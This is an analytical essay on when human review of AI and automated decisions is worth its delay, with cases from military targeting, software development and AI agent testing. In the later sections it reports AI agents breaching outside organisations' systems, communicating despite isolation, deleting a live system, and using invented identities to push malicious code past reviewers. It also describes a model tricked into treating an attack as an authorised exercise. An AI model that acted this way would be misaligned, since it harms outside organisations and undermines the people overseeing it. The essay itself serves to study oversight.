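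Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting a machine's correct output. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, so training didn't seem to help. But these rates probably overstate the problem. The cadet analysis covers 516 rounds, nearly all of the expected total of about 524 easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). It therefore seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the machine.

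The danger is real even if the 44 per cent figure is too high. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

### Twice the code, the same merge rate

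Reviewers may become less careful as a system proves useful. Drawing on 14 expert interviews and earlier research, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues write in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) that operators come to review AI agents' output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions without intending to. The researchers did not measure how often this happens.

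Software companies keep records that might reveal such a decline. In a study published in July 2026, He and colleagues followed 802 developers whose code submissions rose to 2.09 times their baseline. The share of submissions merged into the main project stayed flat, as did the share of merged changes that someone later undid.

The result is mildly reassuring, because if reviewers had begun to approve obviously broken code, their colleagues would probably have had to undo a larger share of the merged changes. But the same rate across more changes still means more faults. If a team used to submit 100 changes a month, merge 80 and undo 2 of those, it now submits 209, merges 167 and undoes about 4.

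The merge rate can't show whether reviewers were as strict as before, because it would also stay flat if the code got worse and reviewers became more lenient. If the team's total reviewing hours did not change, reviewers spent less than half as much time on each submission, on average, although AI tools may have done some of the checking.

Many faults also never lead to a revert. Programmers often fix a small mistake with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

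A company could test its reviewers by hiding known faults among the submissions and counting how many they catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted faults one year and 9 the next, their checking has probably got worse, regardless of the merge rate.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern Iranian town of Minab during lessons. Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the toll at more than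 150, including at least 123 children, and calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children.

President Trump at first blamed Iran, but Just Security notes that missile fragments matched the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States was known to be using in the war. In March *The New York Times* reported the Pentagon's preliminary finding that U.S. forces were responsible.

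The preliminary inquiry traced the error to outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026). Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used the data to work out the coordinates. The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2016 it had its own entrance and a fence separated it from the base, but the database still listed it as a military site.

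In July CNN reported that the targeting system had contained warnings that old records needed to be verified again. According to three people familiar with the matter, whose account is relayed in Aydogan's *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (2026), senior commanders set these alerts aside to move quickly. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and had not reached all the fixed sites. A Greek summary of the same report, Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), adds that a flagged site could go on the strike list only with a senior officer's approval.

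One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main targeting database, so the people choosing targets never saw the note.

AI's part in the error is less clear. According to Klare, officials told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation had told the *Los Angeles Times* that some staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, the targeting software that helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets that day. The school was entered in Maven under its old military label, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Staff had once needed hours to prepare such target lists, but with Maven they did much of the work in minutes.

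Some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

If these accounts are right, people made two opposite mistakes about machines. Some assumed the record was sound because Maven flagged no problem, which is automation bias by omission, a form that the West Point experiment could not measure. The commanders overrode a correct automatic warning. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not published its own account.

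Whether a longer check would have saved the school depends on what the reviewer checked. An extra hour spent on the database entry would not have helped, because the entry was wrong. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, and one from December 2025 showed dozens of people apparently playing in the yard. A reviewer who spent a few minutes looking at a recent image would very probably have had doubts.

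The Pentagon also had specialists in avoiding civilian harm, but Hegseth had cut their numbers by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of the specialists reviewed the school before the strike. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the Los Angeles Times says it is unclear whether one would have raised questions about the site.

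Old records of fixed sites are less reliable than they look. If one fixed site in fifty changes its use each year, about 18 per cent of ten-year-old records will be wrong. It still made sense to update mobile launchers first, since a launcher can move overnight.

Checking all 1,000 targets would have been a lot of work, but possible. At half an hour each, it would have taken 500 hours, or 20 hours each from 25 analysts. The United States and Israel chose the day the war began, so American analysts could have done this beforehand without lengthening the time from order to launch. It might have delayed the start of the war by a few days, and commanders may have feared losing surprise, but a school building could not have been moved in that time.

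The review also failed to make anyone answer for the decision. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. Officials said the Pentagon's own report had been nearly complete for months. Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It does not seem to have been published by early December.

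Feedback has worked somewhat better. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rereads the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. But another CNN report, carried by KEYT, describes the military's first review after the strike as fairly superficial and says a more thorough one would probably have helped, given the gaps in the targeting database.

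### AI agents that reached outside systems

Between April and July 2026, AI agents under test at two companies got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents were in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI took until 20 July, a week after it ended, to find that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" of August.

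Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported that month. Some of the breaches happened as early as April, so the public learned of the first one at least three months later, though Anthropic may have noticed it sooner.

These incidents show how much can happen before anyone looks. They are not evidence that reviewers miss things, because testers normally let agents run without approving each step. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they should have been isolated from one another. Reading these at one a minute would take about 29 working weeks.

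A company can detect an isolated agent contacting the outside world without anyone reading every message, by monitoring its own network and setting an alarm to alert a person when an unexpected connection appears. Bollinger and colleagues list unexpected connections to outside systems among the most valuable signs that an AI system is out of control, though outsiders can rarely see them.

A person can also review only the few actions that are hard to undo. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was asked to fix a routine fault. It judged that deleting and rebuilding the live system was the most efficient solution, and doing so caused a 13-hour outage. An engineer who had to approve only deletions could have stopped it in under a minute.

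### What a three-minute review costs

How much removing a review speeds up a cycle depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose an army needs 60 minutes from first spotting a missile launcher to firing at it, and an officer's review accounts for 3 of them. Without the review the cycle takes 57 minutes, so the army can run it only about 5 per cent more often. The same limit applied to the general whose reserve needed 20 hours to march.

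AI changes this calculation by shortening the other steps. The table keeps the review at 3 minutes.

| Time for all other steps | Cycle with review | Gain in speed without review |
|---|---|---|
| 57 minutes | 60 minutes | 5% |
| 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% |
| 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 100% |
| 30 seconds | 3.5 minutes | 600% |

The 5 per cent figure therefore supports human review only while the rest of the cycle stays slow, as it sometimes will. A Tomahawk flies at roughly 880 kilometres an hour, so one fired from a ship 440 kilometres away takes half an hour to arrive, however quickly software chose the target. Newer versions can be retargeted in flight, so an officer could keep checking after launch without delaying the strike.

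Review can also delay a decision by much more than three minutes if proposals have to queue. An officer who spends three minutes on each can handle 20 an hour. If the software proposes 30 an hour, the backlog grows by 10 every hour, and after six hours a new proposal waits three hours for review. A second officer would raise the capacity to 40 an hour and clear the backlog in another six hours, with every target still getting its three minutes. A commander who looks only at the delay may instead conclude that human review is too slow.

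## Whether speed justifies removing human review

A commander whose officers can't keep up with the software could also let it strike without their approval. A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, makes a careful case for removing human approval from some decisions. Its writer expects people to keep adding value in planning, logistics and most intelligence work, and limits the argument to contests in which an attacker's speed is becoming decisive.

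### The argument at full strength

The writer argues that AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but can't speed up a person's thinking in the same way. As long as a person has to decide, the cycle runs at human speed, and a rival who lets the machine finish the cycle will be orders of magnitude faster.

The main example is computer security, where defenders race to repair newly announced flaws in widely used programs before attackers exploit them. The Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by security researchers, measures the average time from the announcement of a flaw to the first observed attack. By its count, the average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a day in 2026. The researchers project that it will fall below a minute by 2028. AI tools have started to write the repairs, but the repairs wait for a person to approve them. The writer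 says that a review that felt prudent in 2020 is, in some operations, "the step that ensures we lose".

According to the essay, a reviewer either redoes the machine's work, which uses up the time the machine saved, or approves it without knowing whether it is right, which adds delay without adding safety. The essay compares the reviewer to the "digital escorts" in a Microsoft programme that ProPublica exposed in 2025. Pentagon rules kept foreigners out of sensitive systems, so Microsoft had engineers in China prepare changes and paid Americans to enter them. The Americans often didn't understand the changes.

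The case for removing review needs five premises:

1. Relative speed decides the contest.
2. Human review is what slows the cycle.
3. Rivals will drop review.
4. Review prevents less harm than its delay causes.
5. No other arrangement gives the same speed.

The writer doesn't present the five claims this way and hedges some of them, saying only that adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling". Anyone who accepts all five for a particular decision should let the machine make it.

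### Whether speed decides and review delays

Speed decides a contest when one success ends it or when only the first to act gets the prize. Fixing a security flaw is partly like this, because an attacker who gets in first may copy a hospital's records, and fixing the flaw later won't undo that. The claim that being faster than the opponent decides the outcome is therefore more plausible for computer security than for whole wars.

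The Zero Day Clock understates the time most defenders have, because it stops at the first attack observed anywhere and most organisations are not the first victim. Defenders can also disconnect the server or block the suspicious traffic, which is quicker than repairing the program. A machine could do either in seconds without human approval, and a person could undo it in the morning. In this example, speed matters mostly for actions that are easy to reverse.

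Acting fast can also help the enemy. The battery that fired all its interceptors at decoys was faster than its attacker in every exchange. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American policy group ARI, lists false data, deceptive inputs, jamming and changes in behaviour as ways to exploit an opponent's reliance on autonomy.

Removing human review may save little time, because the other steps can take far longer, as they did for the army hunting a missile launcher. If a company needs 223 minutes to find a flaw, write the repair, test it and install it on a few machines at a time, dropping a 10-minute review saves only about 4 per cent of the total time.

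If an AI tool finishes a repair at eleven at night and the engineer arrives at nine the next morning, the repair waits ten hours for a ten-minute review. As in the factories that Stalk studied, nearly all the delay is waiting, and the company could remove most of it by paying an engineer to be on call. Review itself becomes the main delay only when machines have shortened everything else, as in some network defences and in guns that shoot down missiles.

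### If both sides drop review

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. The new text says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Chinese or Russian planners could cite American advances in AI to justify adopting fully autonomous systems too.

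The evidence that rivals are dropping human review is mixed. In Ukraine, where both sides have strong reasons to hurry, full autonomy is still rare, according to a frontline account in The Cipher Brief. Most systems keep an operator in or on the loop and use autonomy to steer through jamming or to finish an attack, though some fire within fractions of a second under rules people set beforehand. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, describes a cyberattack in which a state-linked group used an AI model against roughly thirty organisations, but people still stepped in at a handful of decision points. In 2024 the United States and China also agreed that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, according to Keating (2026) in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*.

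A rival that keeps human review could drop it quickly, however. Just Security reports that some weapons can already choose and attack targets without human input, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. An inspector who examined such a weapon could not tell whether its owner would require a person's approval before firing it.

Suppose two rivals, A and B, play a game in which each can keep or drop human review. A side that drops review alone takes 3 points from the other, and any side that drops it loses 1 point to extra errors. Each cell gives A's result, then B's.

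| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| A drops review | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

Whether to drop human review is again a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides drop it and get −1 each, when they would have got 0 each by keeping it. Neither is then faster than the other, but both make the extra errors.

If errors lose a side 4 points instead of 1, each side does better to keep review even if the other has dropped it. In this game, A's best choice depends only on whether speed gains more points than errors lose, so expecting B to drop review gives A no additional reason to drop it.

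If falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps, whether a side should drop human review can depend on what the other side does. Suppose a side gains 3 points from being the only fast one, loses 8 from being the only slow one, and loses 5 from the errors it makes without review. Neither side should drop review first, because it would lose 2 points overall, but each should follow if the other does, because losing 5 is better than losing 8. Both can keep review if each can check that the other is keeping it, which is difficult with weapons like those that Just Security describes. The 5 points for errors also count only the harm to the side that makes them. When an army bombs a school by mistake, most of the harm falls on other people, so a government may drop review even when the total harm is larger than its gain.

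Errors can also reinforce one another when both sides are fast, as they did in the flash crash of May 2010. Share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly, according to a joint report by the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, and its futures counterpart. A large investor's program had been selling futures contracts at a rate tied to the volume of trading, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and passed them back and forth, which raised the volume and so made the first program sell faster. In one burst, fast traders exchanged about 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

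Nobody could have approved those trades one by one. A rule that the futures exchange had set beforehand interrupted the fall by pausing trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and prices began to recover, although the investor's program kept selling for almost six more minutes. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with giving traders time to enter new orders. CME was praising its own system, but the timing of the recovery supports its claim.

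In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that stops trading in a share on every American exchange for five minutes if its price moves 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Because the rule binds every exchange, none loses business by stopping. A rule that binds every player is the way out of the two-player game, but nobody has the power over armed states that the SEC has over exchanges. A US Senate panel has approved rules requiring that people be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but if they became law they would bind only the United States.

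### Checking without redoing the work

A reviewer can add something without repeating the machine's work, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. A program may need an hour to plan 300 deliveries. A dispatcher with information the program lacked may need only ten seconds to see that it has sent a lorry over a bridge that closed yesterday.

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, told Democracy Now! that a language model the Israeli military was using to translate intercepted Arabic mistranslated a word for "payment" as "payload". The error put people on a target list until someone caught it. An Arabic speaker needed only the original sentence to find it. Khlaaf warned that operators under time pressure often won't double-check.

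The Cipher Brief essay concedes that reviewers catch errors that AI is structurally bad at recognising, and that their corrections help improve the system. It adds that such errors are becoming rarer and that a reviewer can't verify the machine's reasoning. This is true, but she can often test a conclusion without following the reasoning. The dilemma does apply to a reviewer who sees only what the machine shows her, such as an officer given only a name and a score.

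Michael Santoro, a professor of management, goes further in another article for the Modern War Institute, arguing that last-minute human overrides are least reliable when the stakes are highest, because people then have the least time and the most stress. His example is a report that links a white van to a threat. Soldiers must then judge any white van they see by its timing, its movements and what else is nearby. If these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, Santoro says, engineers can build them into a model. If the situation is too new for a model trained on a lot of data, he sees no reason to expect a single stressed soldier to do better.

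This is a strong argument, but Santoro applies it to an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses". A soldier who can radio a patrol in the next street has more information. Santoro also compares the soldier's answer with the model's, but a reviewer can decline to act. If neither the soldier nor the model understands a new situation, holding fire is often the best choice, unless the van is carrying a bomb towards a crowd.

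Santoro is right that someone must choose between missing threats and attacking innocent people, and that rules set in advance can make this choice more consistently than frightened individuals. He wants operators to watch for signs that the whole system is failing instead of second-guessing single decisions. But people are also poor at monitoring. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that almost 30 per cent of participants in an experiment at Volvo Cars let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object.

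### A break-even rule

Whether review prevents more harm than its delay causes depends on how often the machine is wrong, how often the reviewer notices, and what the delay costs. The following rule puts these together. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured all its quantities for a real weapon. Review pays when

e·c·L > D + (1 − e)·f·V

Review prevents ecL of harm per proposed action, where e is the share of proposed actions that are errors, c is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and L is the loss from each error that goes ahead. D is the value lost to delay per proposed action, f is the share of good actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks, and V is the value of a good action.

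Suppose a good action is worth V, 2 per cent of proposals are errors, and each error does 100V of harm. A reviewer catches half of the errors, wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the good actions, and causes a delay that loses 0.1V per proposal. Review then prevents 0.02 × 0.5 × 100V, or 1V, of harm per proposal. It loses 0.1V through delay and 0.98 × 0.05V, or about 0.05V, through blocked actions, so its benefit is nearly seven times its losses.

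If the machine sends her so many proposals that she catches only 5 per cent of the errors, review saves 0.1V but loses about 0.15V, so it does more harm than good. The Cipher Brief writer calls this the worst of both options. With these numbers, she has to catch about 7.5 per cent of the errors to break even. A hurried review may also cause less delay, and if D fell to 0.05V, her review would roughly break even.

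The army would gain more by giving the overloaded reviewer more time than by removing her. Removing her would gain about 0.05V per proposal, while giving her enough time to catch half the errors again would gain 0.9V, or 18 times as much. Hurried approval is worthless here, but that justifies removing review only if nobody can make it work at a reasonable cost. Hiring more staff would be worthwhile if it cost less than about 0.85V per proposal.

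A company that can't afford more staff can send the reviewer fewer cases. Suppose a simple filter picks the riskiest 200 of every 1,000 proposals, and these include 15 of the 20 errors. The table compares the choices.

| Policy for 1,000 proposals | Errors caught | Harm prevented | Cost of review | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hurried review of all | 1 | 100V | 149V | −49V |
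| Proper review of all | 10 | 1,000V | 149V | 851V |
| Proper review of the riskiest 200 | 7.5 | 750V | 29V | 721V |

Reviewing only the fifth of proposals that a filter flags as risky gets about 85 per cent of the gain from reviewing them all. This works only if the filter can find the risky proposals, and it would miss an error that looks routine, such as a school that a database lists as a barracks.

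The Cipher Brief writer similarly recommends that if a reviewer can't really check the machine, its owners should slow it down or narrow its task until she can, or else admit that the machine is deciding and design the controls accordingly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further, arguing that developers should treat the needs of the people overseeing AI agents as seriously as the agents' abilities. They argue that current agents make oversight harder and that long use erodes the skills it requires. Their position paper doesn't measure how much improving the design would help. White, who thinks armed forces are replacing Boyd's loop with a straight line from prediction to action, proposes random audits in which staff must reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine's plan.

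Under the same rule, review can be worthwhile even when the machine is almost always right. In 1983 a Soviet computer reported an American missile launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. Suppose only one such alert in 10,000 were false, an officer caught half of the false ones, and acting on a false alert did a million times as much harm as a correct response did good. If V is the value of a correct response, review would still prevent an average loss of 50V per alert. These numbers are guesses, but they show why a low error rate alone does not justify removing review.

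The rule leaves out two of a reviewer's jobs, taking responsibility and giving feedback. It also treats errors as independent, although a faulty program may repeat a mistake a thousand times in a minute.

### Authorisation in advance

Authorisation in advance is the best answer to the premise that no other arrangement is as fast as removing human review. A captain who authorises his ship's gun to fire at any fast object approaching the ship loses no time when a missile arrives. No person reviews the individual shots, but a person must still approve firing at anything outside the conditions he set.

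Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, compare this to mission orders, in which a commander also fixes how much risk he accepts and what his subordinates may not do. But mission orders work because an officer who finds a bridge full of refugees will realise that his commander never meant him to shell it. A machine holds back only if someone anticipated refugees or trained it well enough to recognise them.

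Oktenli suggests three ways to make such limits hold. The first is to put the check on permission outside the AI system. In the cyberattack on thirty organisations, the attackers persuaded the model that it was running an authorised exercise, so attackers could also persuade a model to ignore a limit that existed only inside it. The second is to make the system pause before a dangerous action and abandon it if permission doesn't arrive in time. The third is to let the system act alone when the stakes are low, for example when it moves a drone to get a better view, but require a person's approval for a strike near civilian buildings.

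These limits have gaps. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew, after its software classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The aircraft had met conditions that its own side had written to identify missiles. Oktenli himself points out that an agent can do harm through hundreds of small steps that are each allowed. A limit on the total helps. If the battery facing decoys had to stop for an officer's decision after firing 10 of its 40 interceptors, the attacker could not empty it before anyone noticed. Abandoning the action is safe only when doing nothing is safe, which it isn't for a ship with a missile ten seconds away.

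People can also choose the wrong limits. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that, after the 2010 crash, a committee advising the regulators said the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news moved the market.

Machines that act on fixed conditions may also complicate a crisis between governments. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* retells a thought experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, in which American ships in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would automatically fire on any Soviet vessel that broke the blockade. Knowing that crossing the line meant war might have deterred the Soviets, but the Americans would first have had to convince them that the weapons really were automatic. The ships also could not have waited for a call before firing, as a human captain could, and a malfunction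 could have started the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

Responsibility for a mistake is harder to assign when nobody approved the action. According to a table of autonomy levels from the National Defense University, it becomes spread across everyone who designed, bought and deployed the system. Santoro replies that military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and could apply these distinctions to engineers and procurement officers. That seems workable if a named person signs the conditions for the system's use, but much less so if those conditions result from settings chosen by several companies.

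Above all, someone must test whether the machine stays within the conditions set for it. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said in May or June 2026 that people must be confident AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires them to perform well under realistic conditions, according to the Department of Defense. The Cipher Brief writer thinks that evidence of such performance doesn't yet exist for most of the autonomous systems that armed forces are fielding or considering, and that an adversary's speed doesn't justify going without it. Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 makes this requirement harder to meet because it presses for the removal of "blockers".

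### Four decisions

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should say which military AI system they mean, because a criticism of one kind often doesn't apply to another. Likewise, an argument for removing human review from one system often doesn't apply to another. The table applies the five premises to four decisions.

| Premise | Ship's defence against missiles | List of planned targets | AI agent changing live software | Release of a new AI model |
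|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative speed decides | Yes | Rarely | When an attack is under way | Not so far |
| Review is the main delay | Yes | No | Only if changes queue | Sometimes |
| Rivals' dropping review matters | Little | Little | Somewhat | Yes, commercially |
| Review prevents less harm than delay causes | Yes | No | Yes for changes that are easy to undo | Depends on who bears the harm |
| No other arrangement gives the speed | No | No | No | No |

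A missile flying towards a ship at 300 metres a second that first appears on radar 20 kilometres away will arrive in about 67 seconds. If the ship's gun can hit it only in the last 2 kilometres, the crew has less than seven seconds to shoot it down, and an officer who takes five of them to approve the shot has probably lost the ship. Suppose 1 per cent of the gun's shots would be errors, each doing ten times as much harm as a good shot does good. Even an officer who caught every error would save, on average, only a tenth of a good shot's value per shot, while the delay might lose half of a good shot's value or more.

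The captain should therefore authorise the gun in advance and decide when to switch it to automatic, because he has time to think about that decision. The case for automatic mode is weaker near a busy airport in peacetime, where an error would do more harm and a real missile would be much less likely. It doesn't matter to him whether the enemy's officers reviewed their own launch, because the missile flies at the same speed either way.

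The case for removing review is weakest for a list of planned targets, because staff can check the buildings while commanders are still planning, as American analysts could have done before the attack on Iran. If the loss from delay is 0.01V and the other numbers stay the same, review is worthwhile when more than about one target in 830 is wrong. The school in Minab was one error among more than 1,000 targets on the first day, and the harm far outweighed the value of 100 good strikes.

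Careful review of many targets takes a lot of work but is seldom impossible. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) cites reports that the 20-second approvals in Gaza, which Israel disputes, drew on a list of 37,000 targets. Reviewing the whole list at that rate would take 206 hours. At 20 minutes per target, it would take about 12,300 hours, or three working weeks for 100 analysts. Some people would move during those weeks, so an officer would have to check their location again before a strike. That second check could be short, because the analysts would already have identified the person.

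Whether a person should review an AI agent's changes to live software before they take effect depends on whether the company can undo them. If automatic tests can restore a setting within a minute, an error might cost only twice the value of a good change (V). Review would then save 0.02V and cost 0.15V, so the company should let the agent act and check the record afterwards. If the agent wants to delete a customer database, an error might cost 1,000V. Review would save 10V, so the company should make the agent wait. The company can also authorise the agent in advance to isolate machines and install tested repairs during an attack, because waiting for staff would give the attacker more time.

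A person can also stop an agent that is trying to deceive. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed that agents in a cyber test had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval. A human reviewer caught it. The institute noted that in several cases only human vigilance, not any reliable technical barrier, had stopped the agents from succeeding. Neely (2026) concludes in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* that approvers need information that doesn't come from the agent.

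Companies may fear that a rival will release a new AI model first, but the contest has no point at which the loser is eliminated, and OpenAI kept its lead despite a two-week pause in the summer of 2026. Delay does cost money. Suppose 30 more days of testing would cost a company £30 million in sales, the model has a 2 per cent chance of a serious fault, and the tests would find half of such faults. The tests would then have a 1 per cent chance of finding a serious fault. Leaving aside false alarms, they are worth doing if the fault would cause more than £3 billion of harm.

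That calculation is for society as a whole. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, it will find the tests worthwhile only for a fault that would cause more than £30 billion of harm. For any fault between those two figures, it would release the model early and other people would bear most of the loss. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, observes that AI companies still have considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which others examine them. A reviewer who works for the company may share its view of what a delay costs, which is a good reason to involve outside evaluators.

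A company can release an AI model quickly and still review it by giving it first to a small group of users and testing it while they use it. This is safer if the model runs on the company's own computers, because the company can then withdraw it, which it can't do once people have downloaded copies.
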